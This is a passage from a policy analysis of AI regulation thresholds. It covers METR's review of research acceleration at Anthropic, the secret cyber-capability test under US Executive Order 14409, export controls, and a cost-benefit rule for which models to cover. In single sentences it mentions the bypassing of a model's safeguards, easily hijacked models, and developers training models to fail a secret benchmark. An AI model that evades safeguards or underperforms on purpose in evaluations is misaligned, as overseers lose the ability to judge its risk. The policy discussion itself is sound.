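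METR also estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the estimate as roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the normal gain were ninefold a year, that range would mean annual gains of between 17-fold and 729-fold. The estimate is too uncertain to show clearly whether the pace had doubled, and METR's comparison period may not match the baseline in Anthropic's policy. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless concluded from the evidence that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

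Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and reported in its system card that the model had not met the AI research threshold, though the company was uncertain. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The day after the release, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a particular model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

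Expectations are worth counting because benchmark scores show faster progress only after research has already sped up, so a company that waits for them may apply its safeguards too late. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

But a law that covers individual models would be hard to apply to this result, because the company has met the threshold while its newest model hasn't, and the models it expects to meet the threshold may not exist yet. Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. It guarantees an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold. Read literally, that guarantee doesn't apply if the company meets the threshold only because of models it expects to cross it. METR carried out its reviews anyway, but a legal duty shouldn't depend on a company's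 willingness to do more than its policy requires.

Lawmakers could instead measure the company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose for other reasons. A developer that expected its research to accelerate past a set rate would have to notify the government, and the rules would then apply to every advanced model it used internally. The EU already requires notice from developers that expect to cross its compute threshold. However, officials can check a compute forecast against the developer's chips and training plans, while a forecast of faster research is mostly judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts for future models. A regulator would need the right to see such forecasts and staff able to challenge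 them.

A law could avoid relying on forecasts by using only Anthropic's first criterion, whether a particular model could replace the research staff. The Mythos 5.2 system card says the model doesn't seem close to doing so. But a law with only this criterion would not cover a company whose human researchers were making progress twice as fast with AI's help.

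## The US designation "covered frontier model" under Executive Order 14409

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its hacking ability reaches a threshold that the government sets in secret. The order sets no test for compute, revenue or general ability. As the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the order doesn't define the term. It only sets up a process for defining it, with a deadline of August 1.

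The order applies to any "AI model" with advanced cyber capabilities, so a chatbot that led every general benchmark but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The excellent hacking model that the hypothetical start-up trained with 4 × 10^25 operations could be covered, even though the start-up had no duties under the state laws. Some commentary describes the designation wrongly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes covered models as general-purpose ones that match or exceed today's most advanced, which is close to the EU's relative test.

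### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to complete two tasks jointly. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and CISA helps defend civilian ones.

The first task was to build a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold. The Director of the NSA determines the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and War Department officials, none of whom has a veto. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which doesn't entitle a developer to see the results, even for its own model.

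The order doesn't make entirely clear how much the Director decides. Read literally, it has the Director decide the threshold, and a later clause leaves it to "the Federal Government" to work out with a developer whether a particular model meets it. De Mooy and other commentators assume the Director decides both.

The second task was to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and use. The developer and the government would choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

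The designation therefore imposes no obligations. The order contains no penalty for a developer that never asks, or that releases a covered model without warning.

A final clause in section 3 bars officials from using the section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers only limited protection, because it doesn't restrict what officials can do outside section 3. Section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. It also prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right against the government in court, so a developer whose 30-day review took 60 days couldn't sue under the order.

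### Thirty days before what

The 30 days run up to a model's release to other trusted partners, which comes before its release to the public. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The chosen organisations get the model next, and the public gets it last, after an interval that the order doesn't specify. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), like several other news reports, describes companies sharing their models with the government before public release.

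Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a draft from May that did count back from public release, and by at least 90 days. Trump declined to sign the earlier draft. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on September 1 and to everyone on October 15:

| Rule | When the government gets the model |
|---|---|
| May draft: at least 90 days before public release | July 17 or earlier |
| Order as signed: up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | August 2 or later |
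| Order as often misreported: up to 30 days before public release | September 15 or later |

On the misreported version, the government would get the model two weeks after the partners it had helped to choose.

The order replaced the draft's 90-day minimum for government access with a 30-day maximum, so a developer that gave the government one day's access would be within the text of the order. If a developer instead allows the full 30 days and then keeps the model with partners for six weeks, as in the example, the government sees it 74 days before the public. The order has no rule for a developer that skips the partner stage and releases a model to everyone at once.

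### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The order's partner stage resembles Anthropic's earlier release of Mythos. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it chose on its own to offer it to around 40 companies and organisations instead of the public, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities*. Trump began his term promising to free AI from government constraints, but Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that the White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful models.

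On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban on foreign access also applied inside the United States, and Fortune (2026) noted that it covered Anthropic employees who weren't citizens.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic said the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards that worried officials was narrow, and complained that the government had given it no detailed written support for its position. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, objected that the decision rested on no formal testing or agreed threshold and had apparently followed a report from Amazon about bypassing the safeguards. The classified benchmark that might have provided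 a threshold wasn't due for another seven weeks.

The legal basis was also uncertain. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But the Commerce Department has previously held that potential access to technology doesn't count as an export, and a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the rules are an awkward fit for this reason. The department could in principle have put the models' weights on its list of controlled items, but the category for them was to come from the January 2025 export rule, which the Trump administration had abandoned.

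Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was more specific. 9to5Mac reports that the company no longer needed a licence because it had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for future releases. The last commitment largely overlaps with the order's voluntary framework, but Anthropic made it while the government was restricting its best products.

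### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on June 26, two weeks after the export controls. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved those companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) put it more softly, saying that OpenAI had told the government which companies were participating. OpenAI had limited the release at the government's request, but argued that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending networks.

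The order of events was roughly what section 3 describes. OpenAI previewed the model with officials for about a month before the partners got it. On July 8, 12 days into the partner stage, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. Officials therefore first saw the model about six weeks before the public could use it.

Yet GPT-5.6 can't have been a covered frontier model under a finished process, because no finished process existed. The restriction applied to all three versions, including Luna, which OpenAI built to be fast and cheap. OpenAI had found that each version got better at hacking when it reasoned for longer. But it judged that even Sol, the strongest, fell short of Critical, the top hacking level in its safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the components of an attack, but didn't assemble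 a complete working attack by itself.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. De Mooy counts about 100 organisations with approved access by early August, and objects that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. The episode also left basic questions about timing unanswered, such as what starts the 30-day period, what justifies extending it and what happens when it ends.

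### What people know of the August framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, so many observers expected the framework to be published. A White House official told Axios that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

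Officials went through the framework with a group of companies the next day, and two accounts of its definition came out of those meetings. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* that a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) describes covered models as closed American models with state-of-the-art capabilities in cybersecurity and hacking, as measured by benchmarks.

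| | The order's text | Reports of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant ability | Advanced cyber capability | State of the art, with national security risks (Axios); state of the art in cybersecurity and hacking (Ramkumar) |
| Models eligible | Any AI model | Closed models only |
| When to involve the government | While a model is under development | As close to public release as possible |
| Who decides | NSA Director sets the threshold | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
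| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | Criteria unknown |

The two accounts could lead to different results. A model that was unremarkable at hacking but excellent at helping people design pathogens might count as a national security risk under the wording Axios reported. It would be outside the framework under Ramkumar's account, as it is under the order's text.

Both accounts say a model must be state of the art, which is a relative test, whereas the order seemed to call for a fixed level of hacking ability. A new model as good at hacking as Mythos 5 could therefore fall outside the framework once several rival models were better. Ramkumar's sources already expected the framework to cover the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to take part.

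The request for nearly finished models also has a drawback. Testers learn more from a model close to its final form, because later training can change its abilities. But a developer that hears about a problem at that stage has little time to fix it and has already spent most of the development budget.

Under the reported security terms, developers would keep models in high-security environments during the review, keep detailed logs of who used them, and limit employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these to be the developer's own employees. If so, the framework covers some internal use, which release-based rules miss. But the limits would apply only during the review, shortly before release.

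OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, a month after the framework was completed. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model went first to a limited set of organisations, with wider access due within days, and OpenAI kept the strongest hacking features for a small group of trusted testers. Astra is also the first model OpenAI itself has rated Critical. The staged release would fit a review under the framework, but OpenAI had its own reasons for it. Because the government's designations are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA considers Astra a covered frontier model.

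### Open models

The reported framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release. The reasons are partly practical, since nobody can recall published weights and a voluntary American review gives the government no leverage over Chinese developers, who make many of the best open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, called the framework the wrong tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, and said the government was still separately negotiating limits on their use.

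These reasons don't explain why the framework exempts an American open model *before* release, when a review would do the most good. The exemption spares companies a wait of up to 30 days, but Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

The administration soon reconsidered. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on August 5 that officials had told companies they were considering an extension. A week later, a White House official told WIRED that the framework would probably include open models within months, once they reached the same frontier level as Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to 凤凰网's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026). Officials shared the smaller developers' worry about a double standard, although some also feared that a 30-day test would slow open models down.

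The official's examples are the best public clue to where the threshold lies. If GPT-5.6 meets the government's threshold, that threshold is lower than OpenAI's Critical level, which Sol didn't reach. The examples also imply a fixed standard, because Mythos and GPT-5.6 won't get better, whereas the standard reported for closed models moves with the state of the art.

No extension had become public by mid-October, when Conner still listed the framework's coverage as an open question. If officials extend the framework, they will have to decide how the partner stage would work for an open model. A developer could give the weights to selected hospitals and banks a few weeks early, but those partners would lose their head start if the weights leaked.

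### The argument over secrecy

The most common complaint is that developers can't predict whether the framework covers them. Theresa Payton, a former White House chief information officer, told Mitchell that nobody really understands what would put a model in the "penalty box". Ramkumar's sources expected the government and the companies to disagree about what counts as state of the art. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will need a review.

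No capability threshold fully meets that standard, but a published one would let a developer test an unfinished model to see how close it is to the threshold. Currently, the developer has to ask the government and may not learn how the government decided.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that companies left out of the August meetings didn't know what the framework contained, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the large companies had read the rules, while the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

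Mitchell's sources say officials defend the secrecy on grounds of national security and because the framework is still changing. The national security argument is strong for the benchmark, because developers who knew the tasks could train a model to fail them, and foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks the NSA considers difficult. It is much weaker for the rules on deadlines, partners and confidentiality. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-innovation think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

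The second defence also has some merit, because officials who expect to revise a document every few weeks may not want companies to build plans around it. But governments and companies often publish rules and later change them, as Anthropic does with its safety policy.

### The NSA's two roles

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, no outside expert could notice. Harmless models would be designated if the tasks were too easy, and dangerous ones would be missed if models had too little time to complete them. Either mistake could last for years in a classified system.

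The reported framework weakens this objection slightly, because officials from several agencies take part in the review. But they all work for the government, and the order gives the Director the final decision on the threshold. The government has also become less open about its other testing. De Mooy cites reports that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration told its civilian testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its assessments of models.

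The NSA also has its own interest in the result, because it breaks into foreign networks as part of its work and a model that reaches the threshold would be useful for that. On June 5 Trump signed a separate memorandum directing security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. Executive Order 14409 provides for limits on how the government may use the models it reviews, but those limits are in the unpublished framework.

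The Federation proposes that the War Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on AI companies for funding. Government officials would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

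The assessors could catch technical mistakes by rerunning the tests and seeing whether better prompts or more time changed the scores. They would be a weaker check on the government's motives, since they work under contract to the department that contains the NSA. Published criteria for choosing partners would do more to limit favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving early access to one political party's national committee and not the other's. Nobody has reported anything like that, but it would be hard to detect without published criteria.

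### Voluntary review or a licence

The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is in effect a licensing system. Adam Conner, who wrote the center's analysis and the October article in Lawfare, accepts that no single step created such a system, but thinks the steps together did. The government punished Anthropic with export controls, OpenAI then limited its release on request, and officials approved the wider launch. Companies that saw this happen will hesitate to refuse a review.

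Critics on the right agree. On the day of GPT-5.6's limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy, which mostly required companies to report to the government.

Officials reply that participation is voluntary, and the law supports them. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, the president couldn't have created a licence requirement without statutory authority. The order cites no such authority, and courts would probably block an attempt to enforce a licence requirement. The White House official who spoke to WIRED attributed the voluntary design largely to Trump's belief that formal regulation would help China overtake the United States.

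For Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July, the practical effect of the review was close to that of a licence. It was not a licensing system in the normal sense, in which selling without permission is illegal, because OpenAI could lawfully have refused the government's request in June. But the government had just shown that it could take a product off the market on untested legal grounds, and a company can lose weeks of sales while it waits for a court. Executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem came to light afterwards.

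What has happened since is harder to judge, because no publicly known case shows what the government does when a developer declines a review or releases a model after officials have asked it to wait. If a company did either without consequences, that would be stronger evidence that the scheme is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite worry, that dangerous models could escape review if major developers stay out. Without pressure to take part, the scheme would have that gap, but critics describe such pressure as licensing.

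Conner, one of the critics, accepts that officials may sometimes need to restrict a model, and allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and review by the courts. Bills already before Congress would define which models are covered.

### A public screen with a classified test behind it

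De Mooy proposes a compromise that would keep the benchmark secret. The government would publish a threshold, based on compute or capability, and give the classified test only to models that reach it. Export rules have worked this way for decades. Officials published thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor performance, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept the government's assessment methods classified.

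Suppose there are 12 new closed models in a year, each from a different developer. Five meet the public screen, and the classified test designates three of those. The developers of the other seven know at once that they are free to release. The five whose models meet the screen know that they need to set aside time for a test, and two of them learn that their models are not designated. Without a public screen, all 12 developers would have to ask or guess.

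Choosing a screen for AI models is harder than the comparison with encryption suggests. Engineers choose the length of an encryption key, so they know before they build a product whether a screen based on key length will cover it. The closest equivalent in AI is training compute, but a screen at 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. De Mooy would add tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for changes made after training.

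A capability screen would fit the order better. Officials could, for example, require the classified test for any model that matches Mythos Preview or GPT-5.6 on a few named hacking benchmarks. A White House official has already mentioned Mythos and GPT-5.6 as the standard for open models, so publishing that standard would reveal little. Developers couldn't be sure before training whether a model would need the test, but they could run the public benchmarks on early versions and plan from the results.

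Any public test gives developers a reason to keep their models just below its threshold, and officials would never run the classified test on those models. Officials could reduce the problem by setting the threshold well below the level that worries them and testing a sample of the models that fall under it. They would need the developers' cooperation or a new law to do that, because the order doesn't let them demand a model.

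De Mooy would also publish the procedure. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to block the release. The review would end in one of a few set outcomes, from unconditional release to a formal restriction, with written reasons and the option to appeal to a different authority. The public would get yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction.

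None of this would expose the benchmark's tasks, so the national security defence hardly applies. Release by default is the most contentious part. If testers found a serious flaw on the last day, officials would have to invoke a legal power at once or allow the release, and lawyers consider the power they used in June a poor fit. De Mooy's rule would at least make officials state which power they were using and give the developer something specific to challenge.

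## Weighing too many models against too few

De Mooy's public screen still needs a numerical threshold, and any threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The number of each that a government should accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### A rule for drawing the line

Suppose that covering a harmless model costs c, failing to cover a dangerous one costs m, and an official thinks a model has a probability p of being dangerous. The expected cost of covering the model by mistake is (1 − p) × c, and the expected cost of leaving it out is p × m. The official should cover the model if leaving it out would cost more:

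p × m > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (c + m)

If m is 99 times c, the official should cover any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If heavier duties make c ten times as large and m stays the same, the cut-off rises to 10 / (10 + 99), or about 9%. The threshold should therefore be higher when the duties are heavier.

Some of California's duties are very light. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. At the other extreme, export licensing can take a product off the market.

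However, m includes only the harm that coverage would prevent. If a dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage and a published safety framework would prevent a tenth of it, m is $100 million. Light duties usually prevent less harm than heavy ones. A duty that costs a tenth as much as another and prevents a tenth as much harm has the same cut-off, so a low cost doesn't justify a low threshold unless the duty also prevents enough harm relative to that cost.

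### Two stages, and tiers of duties

Officials rarely know p for a particular model, but they can sort models into groups and estimate it for each group. In an invented example, 10 of 200 models are dangerous. A compute screen selects 9 of these and 41 harmless ones for testing. Evaluators test those 50 and flag 8 dangerous models and 4 harmless ones. The government covers the 12 flagged models and misses 2 dangerous ones, one at each stage.

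To compare this with other designs, suppose that each harmless model covered counts as a loss of 1 unit under light duties and 10 under heavy duties, each evaluation as a loss of 0.2, and each missed dangerous model as a loss of 99. Evaluators are as accurate on models below the screen as on those above it.

| Design | Models covered | Harmless ones covered | Dangerous ones missed | Total cost, light duties | Total cost, heavy duties |
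|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover everything | 200 | 190 | 0 | 190 | 1,900 |
| Compute screen alone | 50 | 41 | 1 | 140 | 509 |
| Evaluate all 200 | 28 | 19 | 1 | 158 | 329 |
| Screen, then evaluate | 12 | 4 | 2 | 212 | 248 |

With light duties, the screen alone gives the lowest total loss. Adding evaluation spares 37 harmless models, which cuts the loss by 37 units, but it misses one more dangerous model, which adds 99. With heavy duties, sparing those 37 models cuts the loss by 370 units, far more than the missed model adds.

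The decision rule also supports combining the two kinds of duty. One of the 150 models below the screen is dangerous (0.7%), which is too few to justify even light duties. Of the 38 models that pass the screen but that evaluators don't flag, one is dangerous (2.6%), which is above the 1% cut-off for light duties but below the 9% cut-off for heavy ones. Two thirds of the 12 flagged models are dangerous. A government could therefore impose light duties on all 50 models that pass the screen and heavy ones on the 12 that evaluators flag. The extra tier adds 37 units of burden compared with the two-stage design, so it is worthwhile if light duties prevent at least 37 of the 99 units of harm from the dangerous model that the evaluators missed.

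The results depend heavily on how many dangerous models the screen misses. If it missed four of the ten instead of one, evaluating all 200 models would be cheapest under both light and heavy duties. A real screen at 10^26 operations may miss that large a share for some dangers, since several of Anthropic's leading models fell below it.

Existing tiers only partly resemble this design. California and New York assign heavier duties by revenue, which measures what a company can afford, not how dangerous its models are. The EU assigns models to its upper tier by compute, but providers can contest the classification. According to a policy brief from the think tank interface, the drafters of the EU's code of practice expected 5 to 15 providers in that tier at any time, while the 10^25 threshold would have captured about 33 models. The two figures may not conflict, because one provider can have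 several models.

In their comments with Weil and colleagues, Arnold and Bernardo suggest that laws define a covered model differently for different duties. They also list choices for an exemption process, such as who decides (the developer, an outside body or a regulator) and whether exemptions expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes "triaging", in which technically knowledgeable regulators can grant exemptions quickly. Fast exemptions lower c, because a developer wrongly caught by a crude screen bears the burden for weeks instead of years.

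### What compliance costs

The most detailed estimate for Europe comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit. It put the total cost of extra internal testing, outside evaluation, technical documentation and quality management at about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build it. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total was about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of the investment.

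These percentages are low partly because the investment includes buying chips, which a developer can reuse for other models. Renting enough chips for 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, and compliance would cost about 1% of that. The memo's estimate is also for complying with a European Parliament draft, not the final Act. The Future Society chose the draft because it was the strictest text under negotiation, and used San Francisco salaries to keep the estimate high.

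*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* says the EU's code of practice contains no cost estimate. The article mentions a German government estimate of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards, but that estimate is for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, which fall under a different part of the Act.

In September 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule for training runs above 10^26 operations and for large computing clusters. The rule would have required companies to notify the government every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies would be affected and that compliance would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15.

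Industry groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low, according to Rinehart's (2025) *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. One technology executive estimated the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and their first-year estimates for this rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Chatbot estimates that differ fourfold are weak evidence of how much time companies would actually need, but official estimates can be bad too. In a 2018 review, Congress's audit office found that one paperwork estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

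In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart used the same method on an early version of New York's RAISE Act, which included outside audits. The chatbots' estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours of compliance work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Even at $400 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $1.1 million, while the law was aimed mainly at models that cost $100 million or more to train.

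The amended act should cost less to comply with. The New York State Senate's text lets a developer meet the transparency duty by putting the required facts in a system card, a safety document that the leading companies already publish. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

All these figures are forecasts, and California could improve them by asking developers how many hours they have spent complying with SB 53. The forecasts also don't include the cost of the yearly audits that Illinois will require, which are a heavier duty. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

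### What delay costs

Delaying a release can cost far more than paperwork. Suppose a new model would add $2 billion a year to its developer's sales. A 30-day delay, the longest access period in Executive Order 14409, would cost $164 million, more than a hundred times The Future Society's estimate for a large model. The loss would be smaller if the developer used the time for testing it had already planned, or if customers bought the older model in the meantime.

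In summer 2026, GPT-5.6 was available only to selected partners for 12 days before officials approved a broad launch, and Fable 5 was offline for 19 days. The lengths of these delays don't measure what customers lost.

The restrictions could help or harm defenders. A hospital with early access can fix its systems before attackers get the model, but one without it waits as long as the attackers do and benefits only if its software suppliers use the time to fix flaws. Researchers could test OpenAI's complaint that the restrictions held defenders back by comparing how quickly organisations with and without early access fixed known flaws. A short partner stage would protect nearly everyone if most useful fixes came from a few software companies, but the delay would do much more harm if every hospital had to find its own weaknesses.

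### What missed models cost

The DeepSeek models that fell below California's threshold were easy to hijack, which makes them a partial example of a threshold that covers too few models. But the US government's tests of these models don't show how much damage resulted.

Incident reports collected under the state laws won't fill this gap. New York lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but every kind of incident in the act involves a frontier model. If someone used a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations to shut down a power grid, that wouldn't count as an incident. The state's yearly incident reports, due from January 2028, will leave out the cases that would best show whether the threshold is too high. Accepting reports about any general-purpose model would fix this with little burden on developers, since the duty to report could still apply only to frontier models.

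### Where the rule is too simple

The rule depends on a probability, but Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are. If one adviser gives a model a 0.1% chance of being dangerous and another says 5%, a 1% cut-off would cover the model under the second estimate but not the first. The average of the two estimates is 2.55%, which is high enough to justify light duties. Those duties also produce information that can narrow the disagreement, a benefit the formula leaves out.

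It also treats irreversible harm as different from other harm only in size. Officials can exempt a harmless model six months after covering it, but they can't recall the copies of a dangerous open-weight model they exempted. This is a reason to cover models first and exempt them later. Arnold and Bernardo consider open-source systems clearly beneficial at present, and instead suggest a general exemption that officials could restrict after showing that such systems materially increase a particular risk, though people may already have downloaded the weights by then.

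Irreversible harm can also make the rule useless. If an official sets m at a million times c, the cut-off falls to one in a million and almost every model qualifies.

Developers can also change their models to avoid being covered, and heavier duties give them more reason to do so. Suppose the developers of two of the nine dangerous models that pass the screen in the example retrain them with less compute to fall below its threshold. The two-stage design would then miss about four dangerous models instead of two. Arnold and Bernardo would let one covered model stand in for several similar ones when separate filings would only duplicate paperwork, but they think rules against specific harms may have to extend to modified and distilled versions.

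The two kinds of mistake are also connected, because every harmless model in the queue takes up time that evaluators could spend on a dangerous one. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the organisations dedicated to safety evaluation employ only a few hundred people focused on frontier AI. If each evaluation takes five people three months, testing 200 models takes 250 person-years, while testing 50 takes about 63. The paper also warns that high demand could encourage auditors to do many audits poorly.

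Fixed costs burden small companies most. According to The Future Society's figures, the share of investment spent on compliance is 19 times larger for a model trained with 10^24 operations than for one trained with 10^26. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that start-ups unable to undergo even a basic audit might not launch their products. In that case, c includes the value of the lost product and of the competition it would have brought.

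### What divides the two camps

Those who worry most about over-inclusion tend to think the duties cost a lot and prevent little. Lopes Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, calls the burden on harmless models "a compliance tax". Rinehart argues that the real danger with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is access to the materials, and that training a model to behave prevents accidents better than it stops determined criminals. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called Illinois's audits "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. Vague wording is another concern. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that often supports regulation, warning that some definitions in the original bill were too broad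 or unclear.

Those who worry most about covering too few models think the duties are light. The Future Society recommended stricter binding rules for models trained with as few as 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects compliance to be a small fraction of development costs, and would allow only developers that accept oversight to assemble the computing power needed for risky models. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi called the RAISE Act, as it then stood, "centrally a transparency bill" and thought an incident report could be two sentences long.

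Two people who apply the same rule and care equally about safety and innovation can reach opposite conclusions if they hold different factual beliefs. Suppose one thinks that covering a model costs $1.5 million in paperwork and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous. For that person, coverage is justified when the chance that the model is dangerous is above 0.15%. The other expects coverage to cause a delay costing $164 million and thinks it would prevent only $100 million of harm. That raises the cut-off to 62%, so the model would have to be more likely dangerous than not.

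The available cost estimates support the first person's view on disclosure duties and the second person's view on anything that delays a release. The evidence on prevention is more mixed. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 suggests that models can help people plan biological weapons, but a better plan doesn't provide the materials Rinehart has in mind. The argument about materials is much weaker for hacking, because an attacker needs little more than a computer and a model.

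Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, said it would not require many changes from most AI companies. If so, its duties would be a light burden on those companies but would also prevent little harm from them. Most of the act's benefit would come from companies that would otherwise neglect safety or abandon their safety plans when competition got harder.

The camps also differ on what would replace a narrow rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), write that one argument for regulating models is that it puts the burden on developers and leaves everyone else free to use AI as they like. They add that rules on uses are often more onerous than rules on models. Someone who mainly fears excessive regulation might therefore accept a few unnecessary safety reports from developers if the likely alternative is duties for every business that uses a chatbot.

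## Who may move the line, and how

A threshold that strikes a good balance this year may not do so next year, because models get cheaper to train and society's defences change. Laws differ in who can revise the threshold, whether that person can change the rule for everyone or only decide about one model, and what happens if legislators do nothing. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to plan for replacing the measure itself, as well as updating its value.

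### The European procedure

A developer that has notified the European Commission of a training run above 10^25 operations can contest the presumption that its model is among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The developer of a designated model may ask for a reassessment, but only at least six months after designation and with new, detailed reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

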